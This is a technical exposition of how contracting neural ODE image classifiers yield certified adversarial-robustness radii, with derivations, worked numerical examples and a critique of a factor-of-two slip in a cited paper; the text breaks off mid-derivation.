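# Contracting neural ODE classifiers and the robustness radii they certify

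## Background: classifiers built from differential equations, and what it means to certify one

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a neural network that transforms its input by solving a differential equation. Its hidden state x(t) is a vector that changes continuously as an artificial time t runs from 0 to T, and a trained network f gives the state's rate of change. Most other networks pass data through a fixed stack of layers. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues introduced the model in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018) and tried it on image classification, among other tasks.

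Image classifiers of every kind, including neural ODEs, can fail when an image changes slightly. Certifying a classifier at an image means proving that no change below a stated size can alter the label. For most networks, such proofs either take a lot of computation or give weak guarantees. They take little computation when the differential equation is contracting, meaning that any two of its solutions approach each other exponentially fast. A small change to the input then shrinks at a known rate on its way to the output.

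### The model and its layers

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, describe a neural ODE classifier as three maps in a row. With u for the image, written as a list of pixel values, they are

x(0) = φ(u)  (input layer)

dx/dt = f(x, t) for t from 0 to T  (differential equation)

y = ψ(x(T))  (output layer)

The input layer φ turns the image into a starting state. For handwritten digits, Zakwan and colleagues used a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the picture. The state then evolves according to the equation for a time T. Time t plays the role that depth plays in an ordinary network. The output layer ψ converts the final state into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. Many classifiers finish with a softmax, which rescales the scores into probabilities without changing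 which is highest. Training adjusts the weights of all three parts together.

Computers rarely solve such an equation exactly. The simplest approximation, the explicit Euler method, cuts the interval [0, T] into N steps of length h = T/N and treats the rate of change as constant during each one:

x_(i+1) = x_i + h f(x_i, t_i)

In a residual network (ResNet), each layer adds a correction to its own input, so that x_(i+1) = x_i + g_i(x_i). If g_i(x) = h f(x, t_i), this is the Euler step x_(i+1) = x_i + h f(x_i, t_i), so a neural ODE solved in N Euler steps is a residual network with N layers. With h = 0.1, for instance, eight layers carry the state from t = 0 to t = 0.8.

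Replacing residual blocks with a differential equation reduces accuracy only slightly, at least on easy data. Chen and colleagues replaced all six blocks in a small ResNet for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The resulting model had a test error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for the ResNet, and used 0.22 million parameters instead of 0.60 million. Their solver, which was more elaborate than Euler's method, adjusted where it evaluated f to keep the numerical error within a set tolerance, so the effective number of layers varied from input to input.

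As h shrinks, the ResNet matching a suitably regular neural ODE approaches that ODE, and *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) confirms this with an explicit error bound. But a deep ResNet trained in the usual way may not be close to any differential equation. According to *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022), the gap need not vanish with depth unless the corrections g_i vary smoothly from one layer to the next. So a theorem about the equation does not automatically apply to the layers that a computer runs, and how small h must be has to be worked out separately.

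### Small changes, and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier get it wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial examples as the worst-case version of noisy inputs. They take little computation to find, but random noise seldom produces them unless it is large, so a classifier can do well on grainy photographs and still fail on an image that looks unaltered.

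Whether a perturbation is small depends on how we measure its size. Let δ be the list of changes to the pixel values. Its ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change to any one pixel value. An ℓ∞ limit allows every pixel to change a little at once, while an ℓ2 limit restricts the combined change, which can be concentrated in a few pixels or spread over all of them.

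Pixel values are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 so that they lie in [0, 1]. On that scale, the most common benchmark radius in ℓ2 is 36/255, or about 0.141. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, where each image has 3,072 values (three colours per pixel). For these images the radius is tiny, allowing a change of about two thirds of one brightness level in every value, or 36 levels in a single value.

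The radius 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which had results for an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 and needed an ℓ2 limit to go with it. The paper chose the radius at which the ℓ2 ball has roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball, using the conversion ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞, where d is the number of input values. With d = 1,024 this gives 36/255. But 1,024 is the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and each pixel has three colour values. With d = 3,072 the same formula gives about 63/255, so 36/255 is best taken as a convention. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) still reports results at 36/255, together with 72/255, 108/255 and 255/255.

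An ℓ2 limit and an ℓ∞ limit are not interchangeable, even when the balls they define have equal volume. A change of 2/255 in every one of the 3,072 values has an ℓ2 size of about 111/255, three times the benchmark radius of 36/255, so an ℓ2 guarantee at that radius does not cover the change. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that, as the dimension grows, the overlap between an ℓ2 ball and an ℓ∞ ball of equal volume becomes a vanishing fraction of either ball's volume. Sizes and radii below are in ℓ2 unless the text names another norm.

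### What a certificate asserts

The certificates discussed here use two quantities. The first is the Lipschitz constant L of a map, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, so that ‖F(u) − F(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for every pair u and v. When maps are composed, as the three parts of a neural ODE classifier are, the product of their constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof of this rule. The second quantity is the margin, the highest class score minus the second highest, taken before any softmax. A perturbation must reduce the margin to zero before it can change the predicted class, and L limits how fast the margin can shrink as the perturbation grows.

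A linear classifier with two classes shows how they combine, because there the true answer is available for comparison. Let an input consist of two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and let the score be

s(u) = 3u₁ + 4u₂ − 5

with class A where s is positive and class B where it is negative. One can think of s as the score of A minus the score of B, which makes its absolute value the margin. The Lipschitz constant of s is the length of the vector (3, 4), which is 5. At the point (2, 1) the score is 5. The shortest way to the boundary runs straight against the vector (3, 4) and reaches it at (1.4, 0.2), exactly 1 away. Dividing margin by Lipschitz constant gives the same number, 5/5 = 1.

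For two-class networks in general, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, give the certificate as |s(u)|/K, where K is any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. In the linear case with K = 5 it is exact. Suppose one knew only that the constant is at most 10. The certificate would then be 0.5, which is true but half of what it could be. An underestimate is far worse: with K = 2.5 the formula gives a radius of 2, and the boundary is only 1 away. This can happen in practice. As Brau and colleagues point out, a common numerical routine for the Lipschitz constant of a layer, the power method, approaches the right value from below, so stopping it early inflates the radius. (The choice of norm matters even in this toy. In ℓ∞ the boundary is 5/7, about 0.71, from the same point.)

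Multiplying the whole score by ten raises the margin to 50 and the Lipschitz constant tenfold, but leaves the boundary where it was. A large margin alone therefore does not indicate robustness. In a CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer ResNet has a margin of 10.2 at one image, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, half the benchmark radius. A network built to have Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

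A certified radius is a distance within which the predicted label provably cannot change. With more than two classes, it is still proportional to the margin divided by L, with a constant factor that depends on the norm. The aim of *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) was to give each data point a large "guarded area", a ball around it inside which the classifier keeps the correct label.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct, because the proof uses the network's scores and not the true label. If the network mistakes a 4 for a 9 by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image.

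Benchmarks also compare the classifier's predictions with the true labels. Certified accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certified radius is at least ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under particular noise or particular attacks. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) explain how the two relate when attacks are limited to size ε. Exact robust accuracy, the share of images labeled correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε, is generally too hard to compute. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it, since the proven radius may be smaller than the true one, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since an attack may miss a perturbation that works.

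Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 test images correctly. It certifies 55 of those at radius 0.141, and the best available attack within that radius flips 15 of the 80. Its certified accuracy is 55%, its empirical robust accuracy is 65%, and its true robust accuracy lies between the two. A better attack could lower the empirical figure, as has happened to many defences that once looked strong, but no attack within the radius can lower the certified figure if the proof and its implementation are sound.

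### Why contraction helps

In a neural ODE, the hidden state follows a trajectory set by a differential equation. An image and a slightly altered copy of it start at nearby points. In a general flow, their trajectories may drift far apart, and the copy may get a different label. In a contracting flow, the trajectories move closer together from the start. At time t, the distance between them is at most e^(−ρt) times the initial distance, where ρ > 0 is the contraction rate.

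The simplest case is dx/dt = −x, which contracts at rate 1. Trajectories starting at 1.0 and 1.2 are 0.2 apart at first, about 0.074 apart at t = 1 and about 0.01 apart at t = 3. If the rate is zero, the flow is called non-expansive, meaning the distance between trajectories never grows, though it may not shrink.

The flow draws all pairs of states together, including the states of a 3 and an 8, which the classifier should keep apart. Zakwan and colleagues concede that contraction may limit what a neural ODE can represent, but argue that some loss seems unavoidable if one wants robustness. Shrinking all distances does not by itself enlarge the certified radius, just as multiplying the linear score by ten did not, because the margin scales along with L. Training has to preserve a useful margin while the known contraction rate keeps L small.

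Contraction offers a way to avoid two kinds of proof that require heavy computation. The first is exact search, in which a complete verifier encodes the network and the permitted perturbations as a system of constraints, and a solver either finds a perturbation that changes the label or shows that none exists. For ordinary networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero), this problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows very quickly with network size in the worst case.

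Certification can be hard even for very small neural ODEs. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) treat it as a reachability problem, asking whether any starting point in a given region leads to a state where the decision is wrong. For discretised neural ODEs with a hidden state of five numbers, they proved the problem NP-complete when the length of the problem statement grows with the number of steps allowed. If the limit is written in binary, a short number can allow exponentially many steps, and the problem is complete for NEXP, a much harder class. With no limit it is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. These are worst-case results for piecewise-linear equations and a discretisation other than Euler's, and they do not show that any particular image classifier is intractable. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the remaining way to make verification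 tractable is to restrict the dynamics or the parameters; contraction restricts the dynamics.

The other computationally demanding approach is to enclose every state that the perturbed inputs could reach and check that the enclosure stays on the right side of the decision boundary. Its weakness is the wrapping effect, in which the extra space in each enclosure carries over into the next. Suppose the flow rotates a square, and after every 45 degrees the method draws the smallest upright box around the result and continues from that box. Each box has sides √2 times as long as the last, so after eight turns the box is 16 times as wide as the square, which has not grown. According to *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020), this effect keeps deterministic reachability methods out of practical use. Finer shapes than boxes reduce the effect but don't always prevent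 the enclosure from growing without bound. In an experiment in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026), a network was applied repeatedly to predict the state of a system of tanks. An enclosure made of zonotopes (a more flexible family of polytopes) still diverged when the network had eight layers.

A contraction rate bounds the distance between every pair of trajectories at once, so there is no need to search or to carry a set forward. Once ρ and the constants of the input and output layers are known, certifying an image takes one forward pass to compute the margin. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image, needs far more passes and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. But a single contraction rate has to cover the worst pair of states anywhere in the space, which may be far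 from the images that matter, so the certified radius can be much shorter than the true distance to the decision boundary.

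## How a contraction rate becomes a certified radius

The bound on the differential equation, which comes from the derivatives of f, is the only part of a certificate that is specific to neural ODEs. The input layer, the output layer and the margin work as they do in any other network.

### From the Jacobian to the distance between trajectories

Let J(x, t) be the Jacobian of f, the matrix of its partial derivatives with respect to the state. If two states differ by a tiny vector v, their rates of change differ by about Jv. The part of Jv that lies along v stretches or shrinks the gap, and the rest only turns it. Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024), in *Contractivity of Neural ODEs*, measure the stretching with the logarithmic norm:

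μ₂(J) = the largest value of v·Jv over all vectors v of length 1

This number equals the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2, the symmetric part of J. The logarithmic norm can be negative, so it is not a norm despite its name. For dx/dt = −x, it is −1.

Suppose μ₂(J) ≤ −ρ at every state and every time. Take two solutions and call the difference between them δ(t) = x̃(t) − x(t). The squared distance changes at the rate

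d/dt ‖δ‖² = 2 δ·(f(x̃, t) − f(x, t))

To get from x to x̃, move along the straight line between them. The total change in f is Jδ, averaged over the points of that line. At each point δ·Jδ is at most −ρ‖δ‖², so the average is too, and

d/dt ‖δ‖² ≤ −2ρ‖δ‖²

It follows that e^(2ρt)‖δ‖² can never increase, because its derivative is at most zero. Comparing its values at times 0 and T gives ‖δ(T)‖² ≤ e^(−2ρT)‖δ(0)‖², and taking square roots gives

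‖δ(T)‖ ≤ e^(−ρT) ‖δ(0)‖

So the flow, meaning the map from x(0) to x(T), has a Lipschitz constant of at most e^(−ρT).

The argument needs only the inequality δ·(f(x̃, t) − f(x, t)) ≤ −ρ‖δ‖², which makes sense even at kinks, where f has no derivative. *Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines contraction by this inequality, in a slightly more general form that allows weighted distances. The largest value of the logarithmic norm over all states is called the one-sided Lipschitz constant of f, for instance in *Contractivity of the Method of Successive Approximations for Optimal Control* (2022). It gives a much tighter bound here than the ordinary Lipschitz constant, which cannot be negative. For f(x) = −x, the ordinary constant is 1, and the standard bound based on it lets distances grow by a factor of e^T, or 2.72 at T = 1. The one-sided constant is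 −1, which gives the correct factor of 0.37.

The rate may also vary with time. Guglielmi and colleagues integrate the worst-case logarithmic norm from 0 to T and take the exponential of the result. If the worst case is −1 during the first half of the interval [0, 1] and +0.4 during the second half, distances shrink overall by a factor of e^(−0.5 + 0.2), about 0.74. Even if the integral is positive, the flow has a finite Lipschitz constant and the certificate still works, though the radius is smaller. (Finding the worst case for a given set of weights is a problem in itself, which "Enforcing contraction through the weights" takes up.)

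### Adding the input and output layers

Multiplying the constants of the three parts gives a bound for the whole network:

L = L_φ · e^(−ρT) · L_ψ

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm (largest singular value) of its weight matrix, regardless of the bias. If the input layer has norm 2, the equation contracts at rate 0.5 for a time T = 1, and the output layer has norm 1.5, then L = 2 × 0.607 × 1.5 ≈ 1.82.

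Software usually stores a convolutional input layer's filters in a form that reshapes easily into a small matrix with one row per output channel, but the norm of that matrix can be smaller than the norm of the layer. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* proves that the layer's norm is at least as large as the matrix's and at most √n times as large, where n is the number of filter positions that include the same pixel. For a 3 by 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, n is 9, so using the matrix's norm could make L three times too small and the "certified" radius three times too large.

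### From the Lipschitz constant to the radius

Let a be the winning class at an image u, let b be any other class, and let F(u) be the list of scores. The lead of a over b is the dot product of F(u) with a vector that has +1 in position a, −1 in position b and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. If a perturbation δ moves the scores by a distance of at most L‖δ‖, the lead changes by at most √2 L‖δ‖. Class a therefore stays ahead of every rival as long as

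‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L)

The factor of √2 accounts for the worst case, in which the winner's score falls and the rival's rises by the same amount. With L ≈ 1.82 and a margin of 0.6, the radius is 0.6 / (1.414 × 1.82) ≈ 0.233. This is between two consecutive benchmark radii, 36/255 ≈ 0.141 and 72/255 ≈ 0.282.

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, proves the same result for any ℓp norm, with 2^(1−1/p) in place of √2. For ℓ∞ the factor is 2, but L must also be the Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞, and a flow can contract in one norm without contracting in another. For example, the linear system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 1.5x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ contracts at rate 0.25 in ℓ2, but its logarithmic norm in ℓ∞ is +0.5, so it does not contract in that norm.

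The margin has to come from the scores before the softmax. The softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, as Luo shows, and two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a radius certified from the probabilities can never exceed √2/L, however confident the network is. For L ≈ 1.82 that limit is 0.78, whereas a margin of 6 in the raw scores certifies a radius of 2.33.

If the output layer is linear, a sharper version is available at almost no extra cost. Let w_a and w_b be the rows of its matrix for classes a and b. The lead of a over b depends on the final state only through w_a − w_b, so the radius is the smallest value, over all rivals b, of

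(score of a − score of b) / (L_φ e^(−ρT) ‖w_a − w_b‖)

This formula never gives a smaller radius than the first, because ‖w_a − w_b‖ is at most √2 times the norm of the whole matrix. Suppose the network in the example classifies the input as a 3, with the score for 8 lower by 0.6 and the score for 5 lower by 0.9. Suppose also that the row for 3 is 1.2 from the row for 8 and 2.0 from the row for 5. The formula then gives 0.412 against the 8 and 0.371 against the 5. The certified radius is the smaller value, 0.371, which is about 1.6 times the 0.233 from the first formula. It is set by the 5, even though the 8 is the runner-up.

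How loose this kind of certificate is depends mostly on L. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama found that, for an ordinary convolutional network, multiplying the layers' constants gave a value of L about 40 times their estimate of the true one. Using one constant everywhere instead of a local one added a factor of only 1.13, and the smallest perturbation their attack found was 1.82 times the local bound. A contraction rate replaces the long product over hidden layers with the single factor e^(−ρT), although underestimating ρ can also make the certified radius much smaller than necessary.

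### A missing factor of two

The 2 in the inequality for the squared distance is easy to lose. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, define the contraction rate by ‖δ(t)‖ ≤ e^(−ρt)‖δ(0)‖, as above. They then state that a neural ODE has this rate if and only if

J + Jᵀ ≺ −ρI

meaning that every eigenvalue of J + Jᵀ lies below −ρ. But J + Jᵀ is twice the symmetric part of J, so the condition only puts the logarithmic norm below −ρ/2, and the rate it guarantees is ρ/2. The equation dx/dt = −0.6x is a counterexample to the stated rate. Here J + Jᵀ = −1.2, so the condition holds with ρ = 1, yet by t = 1 distances have shrunk to 0.55 of their initial size and not to 0.37. To guarantee a rate of ρ, the right-hand side should be −2ρI. The matrix inequality that Gokhale and colleagues use does have this 2.

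The paper's condition on the weights follows from the same inequality, so its rate needs halving as well. In the main experiments ρ is 2 and T is 0.1. If the condition held everywhere, the flow would shrink distances by a factor of 0.905, where the uncorrected formula gives 0.819, and a radius based on the uncorrected formula would be about 10% too large. At ρ = 15, the highest value the paper tries, it would be more than twice too large. (The paper has accuracies under noise and attack but no certified radii, so none of its reported figures depends on the slip.)

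In their 2022 paper, Zakwan and colleagues do halve the exponent. Their theorem on the sensitivity of the final state has the bound e^(−ρt/2), where ρ is the decay rate of a squared quantity. A reader who takes that ρ for the rate at which distances shrink, which is what the same letter means in the paper's own definition of contraction, will overstate the rate by the same factor of two. The definition also contains an overshoot constant:

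‖δ(t)‖ ≤ C e^(−ρt) ‖δ(0)‖

If C is greater than 1, it multiplies L and divides the radius. With C = 3, the radius in the worked example falls from 0.233 to 0.078, and the flow is guaranteed to shrink distances only if it runs for longer than ln(3)/0.5, or about 2.2 units of time.

### Trajectories that meet only in the end

An overshoot constant is necessary when trajectories approach each other eventually but may separate first. Consider

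dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂

Both eigenvalues of the Jacobian are −1, and every solution tends to zero, so the system is asymptotically stable. The Jacobian's logarithmic norm, however, is +4. Two trajectories that start 1 apart in x₂ are 3.7 apart at t = 1, so a classifier that stops at T = 1 would amplify this perturbation almost fourfold. The trajectories are closer than they were at the start only after about t = 3.6. With a larger number in place of the 10, the separation grows in proportion, so the eigenvalues alone do not bound L.

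The same system does contract in a weighted norm. Scaling x₁ by a tenth makes the logarithmic norm −0.5. Converting back to ordinary distance introduces a factor of C = 10, so the bound at T = 1 is 10 × e^(−0.5), or about 6.1. This bound is valid but well above the true value of 3.7.

In their 2025 paper, Zakwan and colleagues object to using asymptotic stability to establish robustness, because neural ODEs run for a finite time. Two trajectories that would eventually converge can still be arbitrarily far apart when the run ends.

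Eigenvalues are even less reliable when the weights change with time, as they do in many neural ODEs. Guglielmi and colleagues point out that eigenvalues with negative real parts at every moment do not then guarantee even eventual convergence. In a two-dimensional example by Lawrence Markus and Hidehiko Yamabe, both eigenvalues have real part −1/4 at all times, yet one solution grows like e^(t/2). The logarithmic norm in that example is exactly 1/2, which matches the solution's growth rate.

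The condition on the logarithmic norm is both necessary and sufficient for a bound with no overshoot. If μ₂ were greater than −ρ at some state, the distance between some pair of trajectories passing near that state would briefly shrink more slowly than e^(−ρt).

### Why uniform shrinking gains nothing

A larger ρ makes L smaller, but it does not always increase the certified radius, because it can also shrink the margin. In the simplest contracting equation, dx/dt = −ρx, the final state is e^(−ρT) times the initial state. With a linear output layer that has no bias, every score shrinks by that same factor, and so does the margin. Without contraction, L in the worked example is 3, and a margin of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.141. Contracting at rate 0.5 for one unit of time lowers L to 1.82 and the margin to 0.364, so the radius is still 0.141. The larger radius of 0.233 required a margin of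 0.6 after the contraction.

This is not peculiar to linear equations. Take any flow that contracts at rate ρ and follow the rescaled state y(t) = e^(ρt) x(t). It obeys

dy/dt = ρy + e^(ρt) f(e^(−ρt) y, t)

The Jacobian of the right-hand side is ρI + J, and its logarithmic norm is ρ + μ₂(J), which is at most zero, so y follows a non-expansive flow. The final state of y is e^(ρT) times that of the original, so dividing the output weights by e^(ρT) gives the same scores and the same bound L. Every contracting classifier therefore has a non-expansive counterpart with the same certified radius at every image, and a high contraction rate alone does not show that a network is robust.

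To help with classification, a contracting flow has to shrink some differences more than others. If it shrank every distance by the same factor, it would be a rigid motion followed by a change of scale, which a linear output layer could do on its own. In a useful flow, differences that separate the classes shrink barely faster than the guaranteed rate, while differences that don't matter for the label shrink much faster.

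Suppose the state has two coordinates, where x₁ carries the class and x₂ is a nuisance such as the slant of the handwriting. The output layer decides by the sign of x₁ + x₂. At the point (1, −0.5), the score is 0.5 and the boundary is 0.354 away. Now let x₁ shrink at rate 0.5 and x₂ at rate 3 for one unit of time before the output layer reads them. The score becomes 0.582. The guaranteed contraction rate is 0.5, that of the slower coordinate, which gives a certified radius of 0.678. The true distance to the boundary grows even more, to 0.956. In this example, a better output layer could ignore x₂ and make the contraction unnecessary. In images, the changes that don't matter differ from one part of the space to another, and a nonlinear flow can adapt to those differences, unlike a single matrix.

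Ordinary training does not by itself produce a large certified radius, because the usual loss rewards large margins even when they come only from scaling up the output weights. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* adds √2 cL to the score of every wrong class during training, so the right class scores highest only if its original margin is large enough to certify a radius of c. If c is set very high, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but cannot tell classes apart.

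Some experimental evidence suggests that the rate matters little. In the 2025 paper, Zakwan and colleagues varied the target ρ from 0.1 to 15 on handwritten digits, and the average accuracy on clean, noisy and attacked images hardly changed. But their training only encourages contraction near the training trajectories, so the flows may not have reached the targets.

### When the image is a constant input

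In the model so far, the image sets the starting state and the flow then gradually forgets it. Another design starts every image from the same state and feeds the image into the equation throughout:

dx/dt = f(x, u), with x(0) fixed

*FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for image classification. Every image starts from the same state, so a bound of e^(−ρT) on differences in the starting state doesn't help. We instead need to bound how strongly f responds to the image u. Let Lᵤ be the Lipschitz constant of f in u, with the state held fixed.

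For two images u and v, let x and x̃ be the resulting trajectories and δ = x̃ − x. The difference in their rates of change splits into two parts:

f(x̃, v) − f(x, u) = [f(x̃, v) − f(x, v)] + [f(x, v) − f(x, u)]

In the first bracket only the state differs, and contraction makes its contribution to the growth of ‖δ‖ at most −ρ‖δ‖. In the second only the image differs, and its length is at most Lᵤ‖v − u‖. Wherever δ is not zero,

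d/dt ‖δ‖ ≤ −ρ‖δ‖ + Lᵤ‖v − u‖

Since δ starts at zero, solving this inequality gives

‖δ(T)‖ ≤ (Lᵤ/ρ)(1 − e^(−ρT)) ‖v − u‖

The factor in front of ‖v − u‖ replaces L_φ e^(−ρT) in the formulas for the radius. With Lᵤ = 2, ρ = 0.5 and T = 1, the factor is 1.57. Multiplying it by the output norm of 1.5 gives L ≈ 2.36, so a margin of 0.6 gives a certified radius of about 0.180.

As T grows, the bound on the state's sensitivity falls towards zero if the image is the starting point, and the information about the image fades with it. If the image is a constant input, the bound rises from zero towards Lᵤ/ρ, and the final state can still depend on the image however long the equation runs. Control theorists call this limiting bound incremental input-to-state stability. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) states it for inputs that may vary with time, and *Non-Euclidean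 Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability* (2021) extends the property to other norms. If the image also sets the starting state, the two bounds add.

Scale invariance applies here too. For dx/dt = −ρx + Bu, where B is a fixed matrix and u is the input, the state settles at Bu/ρ. Doubling ρ halves the settled state's sensitivity to u, but it also halves the difference between the settled states for any two inputs.

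Huang and colleagues check the flow at the decision boundary instead of relying on contraction between all pairs of states. At the boundary, the flow must point back into the region of the correct class strongly enough to overcome any permitted change in the image. The required strength depends on Lᵤ, which they bound by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices. This condition is less restrictive than contraction, but they have to verify it over the whole boundary.

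### Contractive networks as test cases for verifiers

Contraction proves robustness with so little computation that it can provide test problems with known answers for software that proves robustness in other ways. Such verifiers are hard to evaluate because, for most benchmark problems, nobody knows whether the network is robust. At VNN-COMP, the annual verifier competition, the organisers settle some disagreements by majority vote. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) instead build networks whose robustness they can prove beforehand.

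One of their constructions is a deep contractive convolutional network. It has D blocks, each with an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most λ < 1, after an optional first stage with constant L_front. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no feature at the end changes by more than L_front λ^D ε. The factor λ^D is the discrete counterpart of e^(−ρT), with each block as a time step. The score of the correct class is a constant Γ plus a weighted sum of the changes in the features, and all other scores are zero. The network is robust at the chosen image if

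Γ > ‖w‖₁ L_front λ^D ε

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The construction avoids the problem of shrinking margins because Γ is a bias, which contraction leaves alone. That is fine for a test case, which only has to be robust at one image. A classifier that got its margins this way would give the same label to almost everything.

All five verifiers that Troxell and colleagues tested solved all 50 of these problems, with average times ranging from 2 seconds to almost four minutes. Other constructions were much harder. One pairs up neurons so that at least one of each pair is always active, which many verifiers fail to account for when they treat neurons separately. The verifier Marabou solved only 2 of the 14 problems of this type. Some verifiers also wrongly reported provably robust networks as vulnerable, often because of numerical tolerances. In a separate test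 on networks known not to be robust, a popular verifier certified some of them because of a bug, which its developers have since fixed.

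## The contractive Hamiltonian neural ODE

Certifying a neural ODE by contraction requires a bound on the logarithmic norm of its Jacobian at every state, including states that no training image reaches. In their contractive Hamiltonian neural ODE (CH-NODE), Zakwan and colleagues get this bound from the form of the equation, which they borrow from mechanics. Adjusting one parameter, the damping γ, can make the flow contract regardless of the weights learned in training.

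### Energy, circulation and damping

Take a mass on a spring with position q and momentum p, in units where its energy is H = ½q² + ½p². Without friction it obeys

dq/dt = p
dp/dt = −q

The point (q, p) moves round a circle and H stays constant. A general Hamiltonian system has a state x, an energy function H(x) and the equation

dx/dt = J∇H(x)

where ∇H is the gradient of H and J is a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that Jᵀ = −J. For the spring, J has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Every skew-symmetric matrix satisfies v·Jv = 0, so the state always moves at right angles to the gradient, along a curve of constant energy.

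Damping adds a matrix R that is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues:

dx/dt = (J − R)∇H(x)

The energy then changes at the rate −∇H·R∇H, which is never positive. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2026) uses the same decomposition with one more term, through which outside inputs can add or remove energy. Engineers call such a system port-Hamiltonian.

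The CH-NODE uses R = γI, which damps every coordinate equally. Friction on a real spring acts only on the momentum p. With that damping, the symmetric part of the Jacobian would have eigenvalues 0 and −γ, so the flow would be non-expansive but not contracting.

If H changes with time, the energy balance must include the term ∂H/∂t. *Power System Electromagnetic Transient Stability* (Jiang, Lagoa and Li, 2025) includes it. Zakwan and colleagues omit it and conclude that the energy always falls, but their weights may vary from layer to layer, and changing the weights can raise the energy even if the state stays the same. The omission does not affect their theorems, which depend on the curvature of H rather than its value.

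### The equation and its energy

The energy function of the CH-NODE is

H(x, t) = Σᵢ σ̃((Kx + b)ᵢ) + ½ xᵀ(LᵀL + κI)x

Here σ̃ is a function whose derivative is the activation function σ. For σ = tanh it is log cosh, which looks like a V with a rounded bottom. Training sets the matrices K and L and the vector b, all of which may depend on t, while κ is a small positive constant. The matrix L has nothing to do with the Lipschitz constant, despite the shared letter. Taking the gradient of H and multiplying by J − γI gives

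dx/dt = (J − γI)(Kᵀσ(Kx + b) + (LᵀL + κI)x)

The first term in the large bracket is a small neural network whose output weights are the transpose of its input weights. These tied weights make the bracket the gradient of an energy.

Setting γ, L and κ to zero leaves dx/dt = JKᵀσ(Kx + b). This is the model of Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021), in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design*. It has circulation and no damping, and with fixed weights its energy is constant. (The general form also covers residual networks, if the inverse of Kᵀ replaces J − γI. The CH-NODE paper prints the inverse of K, which works only for symmetric K.)

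Constant energy does not keep trajectories close together. In a two-dimensional example, dx/dt = aJ tanh(x) with a small constant a, Galimberti and colleagues prove that every trajectory is a closed loop and that loops of higher energy take longer to complete. Two trajectories that start near each other on different loops therefore drift out of step until they are on opposite sides of the origin, so even a tiny initial gap eventually grows to the width of the loop. The distance shrinks only if the damping is strong enough.

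### How much damping contraction needs

The Jacobian of the CH-NODE is (J − γI)P, where P is the Hessian of H, the matrix of its second derivatives:

P = KᵀDK + LᵀL + κI

D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of the activation function at the current state. Suppose those slopes lie between 0 and S, as they do for tanh with S = 1. Then the eigenvalues of P, which measure the curvature of the energy in different directions, lie between two numbers that depend only on the weights:

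c₁ = smallest eigenvalue of LᵀL, plus κ
c₂ = largest eigenvalue of LᵀL, plus S times the largest eigenvalue of KᵀK, plus κ

If the weights vary with time, c₁ is the lowest such value over the whole interval and c₂ the highest. Because tanh is almost flat for large inputs, the slopes in D are close to zero in some states, so the matrix K contributes nothing to c₁.

The damping theorem of Zakwan and colleagues uses the relative spread of the curvature, α = (c₂ − c₁)/(c₂ + c₁). Let J be constant, and let ε be any positive number with α² + ε < 1. (This ε is unrelated to the size of a perturbation.) The flow is contracting if

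γ ≥ ‖J‖ √((α² + ε)/(1 − α² − ε))

where ‖J‖ is the spectral norm of J.

Two dimensions are enough to explain the condition. Let J have rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), so that ‖J‖ = 1, and choose coordinates in which P is diagonal with entries p₁ and p₂. For a small difference δ = (δ₁, δ₂) between two states, half the rate of change of the squared distance is

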